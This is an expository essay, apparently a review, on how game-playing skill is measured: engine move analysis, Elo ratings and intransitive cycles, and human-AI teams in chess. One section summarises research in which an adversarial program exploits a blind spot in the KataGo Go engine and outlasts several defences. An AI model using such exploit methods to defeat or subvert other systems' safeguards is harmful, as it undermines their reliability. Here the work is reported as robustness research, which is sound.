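The player's mistake in position 4 was the largest measured in pawns, but it hardly mattered because the game was already won. The mistake in position 3 lowered the player's expected score the most, because it turned an even game into a probable defeat. Expected score is therefore the better measure, although many studies have used pawns.

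In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to compare the world champions by their average loss in pawns, and José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest. He was famous for steering games towards simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid, so a low average loss may partly reflect a player's style. Researchers often leave out the opening moves because players may have memorised them.

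Comparing moves can reveal shared improvement that ratings don't show. Stafford describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues of 125 years of professional tournaments, which found that players born later chose the same move as Stockfish more often. The rise was faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn from strong programs at home. Some of the rise may come from players imitating engines, but imitation would not explain the improvement among those who learned the game before engines existed.

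### Inferring skill from choices

An average loss ignores the alternatives that a player had. Finding the only good move in a position is harder than finding one of five. Di Fatta and colleagues therefore imagined an engine that makes mistakes at a rate set by a number c, and looked for the value of c that best explained a player's moves. The engine's chance of choosing a move is proportional to

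(loss in pawns + 0.1)^(−c)

When c is 0, the engine plays at random, and as c rises, it chooses the best moves more often. The table shows how often the engine would choose each move in a hypothetical position with three moves, which lose 0, 0.4 and 0.9 pawns.

| Loss in pawns | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 8% | 1% |

A player who finds the best move is about 1.2 times as likely to be a "2" as a "1", but a player who chooses the worst move is about eight times as likely to be a "1" as a "2". The method starts by treating all values of c as equally likely, updates their probabilities after each move using Bayes' theorem, and ends with a range of plausible values.

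Di Fatta and colleagues applied the method to seven groups of players, with about 13,000 to 31,000 moves each, leaving out the first twelve moves of every game. The average c rose with each step up in rating, from 1.07 for players rated about 2100 to 1.32 for those rated about 2700. The method calculates c without using players' ratings or results, so this is good evidence that ratings and move quality measure much the same thing, at least for groups of players.

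Di Fatta and colleagues also looked at single games between players rated about 2400. The winners averaged 1.23 and the losers 1.15. Both groups had the same rating, so this gap reflects a difference in performance on the day rather than in capability. In drawn games the average was also about 1.23, slightly higher than for the winners. They suggest that a player who is winning can choose safe moves that are not quite the best and still win.

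Kenneth Regan, one of the three, began this work after accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match. He later developed it into a method for estimating a player's rating from moves alone, which can also help detect cheating. A player rated 2200 who suddenly chooses moves like a 2900 may be on a lucky streak, but over enough moves, secret help from an engine becomes a more likely explanation.

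### Many small differences

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa uses moves to explain why ratings work even though no player has a single number in his head. She imagines a list of every possible position, with the chance that each player would make each move. Each position has an arrow pointing towards whichever of two players, Humman or Neumann, would probably make the better move, and the arrow's length shows how much better. Tessa supposes that about 90 per cent of the arrows point towards Neumann. The overall difference in strength is the sum of the arrows, with more weight on positions that are likely to arise when the two men play.

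These small differences add up. As a rough illustration, suppose a game lasts 40 moves and every arrow is worth a hundredth of a point. Neumann gains 0.01 on 36 moves and loses 0.01 on four, for a net gain of 0.32 points. If the game starts even, this raises his expected score from 0.5 to 0.82, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 260 points. Humman might therefore lose most of their games without seeing anything remarkable in any one of Neumann's moves.

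The results from Di Fatta and colleagues are consistent with this. In the three-move position above, an engine with the value of c for players rated 2100 would choose the best move 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for an engine with the value for players rated 2700. Under the Elo formula, this 600-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.97.

Tessa's figure of 90 per cent is only an illustration, and averages for groups of players cannot confirm it. In many positions strong and weak players would make the same move, so the arrow would have no length. Humman could also be better in some positions, as long as they are too few to make up for the rest.

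### Accuracy and winning

Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, combined moves with results, using about 1.57 billion moves from nearly 22 million games. For each game, he added up a player's losses in expected points, with Stockfish as the reference, and subtracted the total from the result:

raw score = result − total loss

A player who wins but makes mistakes worth 0.4 points therefore has a raw score of 0.6. Ismail then converted the raw scores to a scale like that of an IQ test, on which ordinary players on the website Lichess average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. He calls the result Game Intelligence, but it measures only how well someone plays a particular game. The table shows some of the averages.

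| Player | Games | Game Intelligence | Total loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World championship games* | | | |
| Carlsen | 56 | 161 | 0.41 |
| Anand | 88 | 159 | 0.40 |
| Kasparov | 197 | 158 | 0.52 |
| Tal | 42 | 146 | 1.11 |
| Steinitz | 115 | 143 | 1.30 |
| *All elite games* | | | |
| Fischer | 640 | 157 | 0.75 |
| Carlsen | 1,187 | 157 | 0.66 |
| Kasparov | 1,188 | 157 | 0.71 |

Carlsen has the highest score in world championship games. Viswanathan Anand was more accurate by 0.01, but that difference means little, and Carlsen ranks higher because he had better results. By Ismail's formula, the averages imply that Carlsen scored about 0.6 points a game and Anand about 0.5. The effect of results is clearer for Bobby Fischer, who won so often that his overall score is almost the same as Carlsen's, even though his moves were significantly less accurate by Stockfish's standard.

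Ismail suggests that Carlsen and Fischer have a talent for provoking mistakes. A player may choose a move that is slightly worse against perfect replies because a human opponent will find it hard to answer. But opponents may also make more mistakes because they are weaker, so a player's results can be better than his accuracy would suggest even without this talent. Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of their opponents because he thought ratings had become inflated over the years. Fischer often faced players well below his own level, while Anand's opponents in world championship games included Carlsen.

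### Is the reference good enough?

Stockfish plays very well but not perfectly. If it misjudges a position, a grandmaster who understands the position better will appear to have made a mistake. Players who favor the same kinds of moves as the engine will also look better than equally good players who do not.

People trust an engine's judgement because it wins games, so move analysis still depends on results to choose the engine. The engine can make mistakes, as long as it is right much more often than the players when they disagree with it and does not favour one of them. Di Fatta and colleagues used Toga II, set to look only ten half-moves ahead. They did not expect it to outplay the strongest people in their sample, but it could apparently still find most of those players' inaccuracies. An engine this weak probably makes the best players look more alike than they are, because it misses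 some of the mistakes that separate them.

When the reference is weaker than the player it evaluates, the player's average loss can be negative. Ismail measured engines' losses using their opponents' evaluations, and the best version of Stockfish averaged −0.29. After its moves, its opponents repeatedly evaluated their own positions as worse than they had expected, so it was better than they were. But NagaSkaki, a much weaker program, averaged −0.23, presumably because its own opponents were weak. A negative loss shows that an engine is stronger than the opponents that evaluated it, but gives little information about how it compares with other engines.

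In some endings, researchers can avoid these problems because they know what perfect play is. An endgame tablebase gives the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, the current limit, including the kings. To build one, a computer starts with every checkmate and works backwards. It marks a position as won if the player to move has a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

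With a tablebase as the reference, a move can lose only half a point or a whole one. If a player has two winning moves, which an engine rates at +6 and +2, choosing the lower-rated one loses four pawns by the engine's measure but nothing by the tablebase's, because the position is still won. An early version of the method used by Di Fatta and colleagues took endgame tables as its reference, so it did not rely on engine evaluations. If engines and tablebases rank players in the same order in these endings, that is some reason to trust engines in other positions, though not proof, because a position with thirty pieces may require different skills.

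Checkers is one of the few serious games in which perfect play is known from the first move. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues completed a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They combined a forward search from the start with tables covering every position of ten or fewer pieces, and their program, Chinook, can no longer lose.

Even a perfect reference cannot always show which of two players is better. Two checkers players who never make a losing move would both draw every game with Chinook. One of them might still beat ordinary opponents far more often, by choosing the drawing moves that people find hardest to answer. All drawing moves get the same rating under a perfect reference, so only results against other people could show the difference.

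## When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose that A wins 70 per cent of games against B, B wins 70 per cent against C, and C wins 70 per cent against A, with no draws and each pair playing equally often. Each player wins half of its games, so the Elo system gives all three the same rating and predicts that every game is even. That prediction is wrong for all three pairs, and more games would not correct it, because the ratings already fit each player's total score exactly.

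Results like these form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any ranking of the three players places at least one of them below a player he usually beats. If cycles were common in chess, it would often make little sense to call one player better than another, except against a particular opponent.

### Splitting results into two parts

Under the Elo formula, A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. The odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A should therefore multiply to 1. In the example, they multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning chances exactly only if the odds multiply to 1 around every group of three players.

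When results form a cycle, Balduzzi and colleagues split them into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They first express each player's advantage over each opponent in rating points, using the logarithm of the odds. A player's rating is his average advantage over the group, counting zero against himself. The gaps between these ratings are the transitive part, and the rest is the cyclic part. The table shows the calculation for invented results in Humman's club.

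| Pair | Actual advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann over Humman | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| Humman over Chimzee | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| Neumann over Chimzee | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Neumann's rating is 100, Humman's is 0 and Chimzee's is −100. Elo predicts that Neumann will score 76 per cent against Chimzee, but he actually scores 64 per cent. The three men still don't form a cycle, because Neumann beats both others. Chimzee would beat Neumann only if the cyclic part were larger than 200 points. So a cyclic part can make predictions less accurate without making the ranking wrong.

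According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), most real games have both parts. Balduzzi and colleagues examined a true cycle, already known from earlier work, among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that estimates who is winning (the value version) and the other using a network that suggests moves (the policy version). The third was Zen, an unrelated program. The table shows the first-named program's chance of winning. The last column comes from an extended system that gives each player two extra numbers to represent how styles interact.

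| Match | Actual | Elo | Extended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, and the extended system picks the right one in all of them.

### Other limits of a single rating

When results don't fit the Elo formula, ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A and C in the first example never met, A's rating would settle about 147 points above B's, and B's about 147 above C's. Elo would then predict that A would score 84 per cent against C, although C would win 70 per cent of their games. If A and B never met instead, B would come first and A last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the winning chances don't fit the formula,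 at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. If the way of pairing them stays fixed and the games connect all the players, the ratings tend towards a single set of values.

A player can therefore gain rating points by choosing opponents whose style suits him. Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that entering many copies of a program in a tournament inflates the ratings of the programs that beat it.

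Even when there is no cycle, Elo can rank a player above someone who usually beats them. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel describe a family of such three-player games in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022). Suppose the first player beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 95 per cent of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, the first player scores 110 points and the second scores 140. Elo ranks the second player higher, although the first usually beats both opponents. The second player is more capable if capability means average score, but the first is more capable by the head-to-head definition.

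Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength and a "consistency", meaning how reliably he beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. The first player in the example could then have the greatest strength but low consistency.

These faults often matter less in practice than in theory. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compares how well several rating systems predict the next game. Real results did not fit the Elo formula, yet Elo and similar simple systems predicted chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft better than systems that could represent more patterns. This is probably because a system with more numbers per player needs more games to estimate them.

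### Whether a good move depends on the opponent

In Yudkowsky's story, Tessa explains differences in chess strength by imagining an arrow at every position that points to whichever player would probably make the better move. A commenter on the story objects that she needs to prove, not assume, that one move can be better than another regardless of the opponent. Perhaps a certain knight move is good against players who rely on long-term strategy and bad against players who look for tactics. Chess could then be structured like rock-paper-scissors, and the arrows would point in different directions for different opponents.

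The same commenter offers a reply from game theory. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is also finite, because the rules eventually end any game in which nobody makes progress. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which applies to every finite zero-sum game for two players:

max_x min_y S(x, y) = min_y max_x S(x, y) = v

Here S(x, y) is the first player's expected score when he uses strategy x and his opponent uses strategy y. A strategy is a plan for every situation and may include random choices. The left-hand side is the highest expected score the first player can guarantee even if his opponent knows his strategy. The middle is the lowest expected score the opponent can hold him to, even if he knows the opponent's strategy. The two are equal by the theorem, and the number they share, v, is the value of the game.

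In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time can expect half the points against anybody. Chess players don't need to randomise, because both can see the whole board. In principle, the method used to build endgame tablebases could label every position a win, a draw or a loss with best play. Nobody knows the label of the starting position, though most experts expect a draw. Whatever the label, a perfect player will score at least half the points on average if the two players take turns with the white pieces. Nobody can beat a perfect player over a long match, so a perfect player can't belong to a cycle.

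So a chess move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss is, in one sense, bad whoever the opponent is. But the best choice among moves that preserve the result may well depend on the opponent, as the commenter suggested.

The theorem doesn't determine how imperfect players compare with one another. Neumann, Humman and Chimzee can still form a cycle even though a perfect strategy exists, because none of them can play it.

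The theorem also does not imply that a perfect player would win the most games. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament, a player might face ten weak opponents, of whom six always choose rock, two paper and two scissors. A player who chooses at random can expect five points from the ten games. One who always chooses paper gets seven, from six wins and two draws, although anyone who noticed his habit could beat him every time. The random player does worse against this field but can expect to break even against any opponent. Which of them an organiser should call more capable depends on whether the opponents are fixed or can learn.

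### Where cycles are common

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. People would give up a game if they didn't improve with practice, so stronger players must mostly beat weaker ones. But a game is also more interesting if it has many styles, each good against some of the others. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends because few strategies are nearly perfect and few lose to everything.

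Testing this required measuring the width at each level. The method was to find a mixture of strategies that no single strategy could beat on average, put the strategies in that mixture into the first group, remove them, and repeat the process until no strategies were left. If every stronger strategy beats every weaker one, each group contains one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a single group contains all three. Large groups are therefore a sign of cycles. When whole groups compete, earlier groups are at least as strong as later ones.

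Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games they created about a thousand computer players by varying how far ahead a program searched and which random numbers it used, and added some players that tried to lose. For StarCraft II they used versions of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program. In all nine games the groups were largest at medium strength, though in 3×3 Go some cycles remained even among the strongest strategies. But in Colonel Blotto, a game from economics textbooks in which players secretly divide their soldiers among battlefields, the groups kept growing as strategies became stronger.

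The study shows that cycles occur among computer players created by varying the settings of a search program, but people don't choose their strategies that way. It also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to send the opponent a code number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including a huge cycle. No human would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how often ordinary players form cycles.

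The shape of a game also affects how programs learn. In one simulation, a program repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a small group of strategies with a new one that beat the group on average. The program cycled through strategies, and the newest were often no better than ones it had discarded earlier. When the group was large enough to include many styles, the process nearly always reached the best strategies. A program can therefore keep beating its recent versions without becoming stronger overall.

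### Cycles among human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2022), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang used more than a billion human games from two chess websites, Lichess and FICS. They turned samples of these games into a table of results, grouped the strategies by the same method as Czarnecki and colleagues, and also counted cycles of three directly. They found the spinning-top shape again. Players' ratings also tended to rise more slowly at levels where cycles were more common, perhaps because a player who learns to beat one style there becomes more vulnerable to another. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper about a program for xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports that cycles among human xiangqi players are also most common at middling ratings.

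Any count of cycles has to allow for luck. If three equal players each play the others once without draws, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles, so a quarter of such groups will appear to form a cycle even if none really does. If each player is instead about 191 rating points above the next, which gives the stronger of the two odds of 3 to 1, the share falls to about 11 per cent. Luck alone can therefore make cycles seem more common among players close in strength, unless each pair has played many games.

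Bertrand and colleagues examined how their results changed as they required more games per pair of players. In 4.7 million Lichess games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200, the main pattern was fully transitive when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games against each other. These players were all strong, so the finding is consistent with a spinning top that narrows towards its upper end, but it can't confirm the bulge in the middle. In 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, the results were less transitive than in chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

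These studies give some support to Humman's doctrine of different strengths. But if they are right, style matters most among middling players and least in the "top tier", where he thinks he belongs. The cycles also occur mostly between players of similar strength, so they would not help him against Assi.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

Programs far stronger than people can still have weaknesses that weaker players exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found such weaknesses in OpenAI's Dota 2 program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) deliberately searched for them in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but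 human amateurs could beat the adversary.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounding it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, although an attentive amateur would have noticed the danger. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and used it to beat leading Go programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on positions typical of the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trick with a ring of stones.

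KataGo beat ordinary amateurs, the adversary beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. The adversary was highly capable in the narrow domain of beating KataGo, but it was not a good Go player. The cycle is a serious problem for any definition of "more capable" that relies on head-to-head results alone.

Whether KataGo was still more capable than the amateurs depends on which opponents the domain includes. KataGo was far better against people playing in the usual way, and it was the better source of advice on ordinary positions. But it did not dominate the amateurs, because they could correctly judge certain ring-shaped groups that it misjudged. It was also not efficient relative to anybody who knew the attack, since they could predict its mistake. An amateur who had mastered the attack would beat KataGo in a match but still lose to professionals whom KataGo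 would beat easily.

The conditions also favoured the attackers. The adversary had practised against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats, whereas a human champion who lost to the same trick several times would probably work out what was going wrong. KataGo together with a team that retrains it after each defeat is a different agent from KataGo alone, but the experiments on defences suggest that even this larger agent might have remained vulnerable for some time.

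### Games in which both players can gain

The minimax theorem does not apply to games in which both players can gain, such as negotiations. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) argues that the meaning of "superhuman" in these games is not always clear and depends partly on how people actually play.

His main example is the centipede game. In one version, two players alternate for up to ten turns, each choosing to stop or continue. A player who stops on the first turn gets 2 points and the other gets 0. The payoffs for stopping and for the other player each rise by one with every further turn, so a player who stops on the tenth turn gets 11 and the other gets 9. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12.

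On the tenth turn, a player does better to stop and get 11 than to continue and get 10. The player on the ninth turn can foresee this, and should stop to get 10 rather than 9. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so two players who reason this way will stop at once, leaving the first player with 2 points and the second with 0. Experiments have repeatedly found that people playing long versions of the game rarely stop at the first opportunity, and they earn much more as a result. A program that always stopped at once would never score less than its opponent when it moved first, but it would earn far less than most people do.

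Ismail therefore sets three conditions for a superhuman program. It must outscore a representative human in at least one game, the human must not outscore it in any game, and experts must never judge its strategy to be below average for a human population. He then proves that no program can meet all three if the human knows its strategy, always chooses the best response to it, and has a mind the program cannot predict. For example, to avoid being below average in a long centipede game, the program must often continue on the first turn. But a human who knows when it plans to stop can stop one turn earlier and score two points more than the program.

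The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as Ismail acknowledges. A superhuman program would be possible if the human could not read the program's strategy or did not respond to it optimally, or if the program could predict the human's choices. The human in the proof has an even greater advantage than the Go attackers, who had to discover KataGo's weakness by practising against it. Outscoring the other player is also a strange aim in a game where both can gain. A player who cares only about his own total should prefer 9 points to 2, even if his opponent gets 11.

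Even without the impossibility proof, which agent does better depends on the population it plays against. Suppose two programs always move first, and one stops on the first turn while the other stops on the ninth. Against people who stop at their first opportunity, the first program earns 2 points a game and the second earns 1. Against people who would continue until the tenth turn, the first program still earns 2, but the second earns 10.

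## Experiments in which a weaker player advises or joins a stronger one

A player who is worse than a champion at every part of chess might still be able to help the champion. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Humman believes that David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a theorem about trade, guarantees this. Humman takes the law to mean that people always do better with help, even from somebody worse at the job.

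### What comparative advantage guarantees

Tessa replies with an example of two countries that make sausages and buns. The table shows how much labour each item takes.

| Country | One sausage | One bun |
|---|---|---|
| Without machines | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| With machines | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

The country with machines makes both buns and sausages faster, but it can still gain by trading one bun for one sausage. It spends a minute on the bun and receives a sausage that would have taken it two minutes. The other country spends an hour on the sausage and receives a bun that would have taken it two hours.

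The country with machines saves only one minute on each exchange. If shipping a bun and checking the imported sausage for rot take more than a minute of its labour, it should make its own sausages. Tessa thinks help from Humman would have the same problem. Suppose Assi has an hour to study openings and can check one line a minute, while Humman needs ten minutes a line. If they work separately, they check 66 lines between them, compared with 60 for Assi alone. But if Assi has to spend two minutes on each of Humman's six lines, explaining it and checking the answer, he has time for only 48 of his own, and the total falls to 54.

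Tessa also doubts that Ricardo's law applies to choosing a move. The law is about quantities that can be added together, such as the sausages a country makes and the ones it imports. A chess player makes only one move at a time, so a worse suggestion adds nothing to a better one. Suppose Assi and Humman look at 100 positions, each with two plausible moves, only one of which is right. Assi finds the right move in 90 positions and Humman in 60, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right in 54 positions, only Assi in 36, only Humman in 6 and neither in 4.

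| How they choose | Right moves out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Humman alone | 60 |
| Toss a coin whenever they disagree | 75 |
| Assi alone | 90 |
| A perfect judge picks whenever they disagree | 96 |

Humman assures Tessa that he wouldn't make anything worse, but giving him an equal say would lower Assi's total from 90 right moves to 75. Humman could still help, because he is right in six positions that Assi gets wrong. Assi benefits only if he recognises some of these without deferring to Humman too often in the other 36 positions where they disagree. If he follows Humman in five positions and Humman is right in three of them, Assi's total rises from 90 to 91.

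So B may be able to help A even if A is more likely to be right in every position, provided that B is sometimes right when A is wrong and that A has some way of telling when that happens. Both conditions depend on the two players and how they work together, and neither follows from a theorem about trade.

### Human–engine teams

Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 were open to humans, engines, and teams of a human and an engine, known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs won all eight, although engines were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said they had learned which positions their engines handled badly.

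*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examined what makes a person good at centaur chess, in which people play with the help of an engine. It compared the results of 112 people who had entered centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017 with the same people's results in ordinary chess. In ordinary chess, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a player's own rating made almost no difference. Results did depend on how well the player had done in earlier centaur games, which was unrelated to their rating. A difference of one standard deviation in this skill changed the chance of winning by about eight percentage points.

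Engine strength did not predict results either, probably because anybody could download a very strong engine. A centaur with a weak one might still have done worse. The players had an average rating of about 1800, while their engines averaged 3155, so few players can have helped by calculating better. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that they helped by choosing an engine, adjusting its settings and preparing surprises for particular opponents. But successful players may also be those who seldom overrule the engine. Centaurs played only other centaurs, so the results cannot show whether the best of them would have beaten the same engine playing without a human partner.

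### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, so a human partner has plenty of time to contribute, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. *Artificial Intelligence and Correspondence Chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how much harder winning became. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

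Edwards had previously beaten engine users by finding ideas that their engines had not found. In one game, engines recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the opponent could draw by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved his rook instead and won a different endgame. Against the Russian correspondence champion in 2017, he prepared a winning bishop move that seemed to lose a piece until a capture four moves later. He had the idea himself and checked it with a computer.

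By the 2020 world championship final, Edwards could still plan further ahead than engines searched, but his plans no longer won games. In one game he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a single pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a draw under the rules. He blames the arrival of neural-network engines, and thinks that slow manoeuvring in blocked positions may be the main hope left for human players.

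The next champion will have even fewer wins if current results continue. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the ICCF in August 2026 that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th world championship final had finished, all as draws.

### Had human advice stopped helping by 2016?

On Arbital's scale, engines stopped benefiting from human advice in about 2016, when centaurs were supposedly starting to lose to engines playing alone. Edwards's win in 2017 suggests that this date is slightly too early for correspondence chess, where a human idea could still decide a game between two people with engines. But this is only one game, which Edwards chose as an example of his success, and a stronger engine with more time might have found the move without him.

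Recent correspondence results fit the claim that people no longer add anything, but they would look much the same if people still helped a little. When both engines play almost perfectly from a balanced position, the game will be drawn even if one human partner has improved a few moves. The Spectator notes that matches between engines also produce very few wins, and that the Top Chess Engine Championship therefore starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings. A participant in the online forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) reported that correspondence players were trying a tournament with such openings.

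A better test of Arbital's claim would match an engine against a team of a human and the same engine, with equal hardware and thinking time, from unbalanced openings. They would play each opening twice, so that each side had the favourable colour once. If the team scored no more than half the points over a long series, that person's help would be worth nothing under those conditions. Without such a match, we can only say that people probably add little or nothing to today's best engines in ordinary positions, and nobody has established when this became true.

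### A simulated centaur

A human partner both suggests moves and decides whose suggestion to follow, and experiments with programs can separate these two roles. Shoresh and Loewenstein built a team from two programs, Maia and Leela. Maia imitates human players, here those rated about 1900, while Leela learned only by playing itself. Both chose moves without looking ahead. When they suggested the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions.

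The teams played 1,000 games under each manager against a weak version of Stockfish. The table shows their scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, looking one half-move ahead | 48% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result at any depth | 50% |
| Team managed by a specially trained network | 54% |
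| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

The trained network received the position as input, but not the two suggested moves. It had learned from the results of games when to rely on Maia and when to rely on Leela. The oracle could simulate the opponent's actual replies to each suggestion. Its score shows that good choices between the two could have won many more games, but no manager could know those replies in a real game.

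A strong Stockfish manager would have scored 94 per cent against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but it scored no more than 50 per cent when choosing between Maia's and Leela's suggestions. This was partly because it could play only moves that one of them had suggested. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it also evaluated each suggestion as if a player of its own strength would finish the game, and so chose positions that its weaker team-mates couldn't handle. The team still did better than either Maia or Leela alone.

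The team's advantage disappeared as the gap between its members grew. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, matching the team against stronger opponents each time. The Stockfish manager and the trained network both still did better than Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still did much better than Leela with all three, usually by following Maia in only a few positions. A much weaker partner may therefore make valuable suggestions, but so rarely that looking for them can do more harm than good.

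These results also qualify the finding that centaur players do not need to be good at chess. Parts of the trained network responded more to pieces under attack than to others, so it had apparently learned something about the game. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that someone who knew nothing about chess would make a poor centaur. Krakowski and colleagues could not test this because everyone in their sample was a registered player.

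### Is the strongest player the best team-mate?

When a strong player shares a game with a beginner, the best move may be one that the beginner can follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) by pairing strong chess engines with a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100 on Lichess. Players at that rating are weaker than about four-fifths of the site's players. A coin toss before each move decided which partner played it, and the two could not consult.

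One team's strong player was always Leela, which this time looked ahead and played at a rating of about 3050. The other team had one of three engines designed to work with weaker partners. Tree looked ahead as if Maia would make all the moves. Expector looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for each possible result of the coin tosses. Attuned was a version of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams. Hamade and colleagues also tried Maia as both partners. The table gives each engine's score against Leela, alone and as part of a team.

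| Engine | Playing Leela alone | With a weak partner on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Expector | 14% | 66.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55% |
| Maia | 0% | 7.5% |

Tree lost nearly every ordinary game to Leela but won the team contest. Maia did badly in both, so being weak or similar to the partner was not enough to do well in the team contest. Hamade and colleagues found the same pattern in "hand and brain" chess, in which the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one decides where to move it. Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often gives up the best move for one that suits the partner better.

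These engines were better than Leela at chess with a particular kind of partner, which is a different domain from ordinary chess, so the results do not mean that they were better at chess itself. Part of their success came from exploiting the other team's weak player, whereas a good team-mate in the everyday sense would do more to help its partner. Hamade and colleagues made one version of Expector that only tried to cause mistakes by the opposing beginner, which scored 62.5 per cent, and another that only tried to help its own partner, which scored 57 per cent.

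The engines' advantage also depended on having an accurate model of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong but played very differently, the original Expector scored only 44 per cent. It did better when partnered with models of 23 individual Lichess players, clearly beating Leela's team with 18 of them, but its median score was only 53.3 per cent. Every player was a program, so these experiments don't show whether the engines would suit human partners.

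### Advice from AI outside chess

In most experiments on human–AI teams, a person sees a program's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured how well the person performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in average performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size.

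| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The teams did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better partner alone. They outperformed the better partner when it was the human and did worse when it was the AI. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of cases, so the losses mainly show what happens when the weaker partner can overrule the stronger one, not that the human knew nothing useful. Testing whether the human's knowledge was useful would require the AI to hear the person's opinion and then decide, as Assi would if he consulted Humman.

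Two tasks from the same research project illustrate the difference. The program was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

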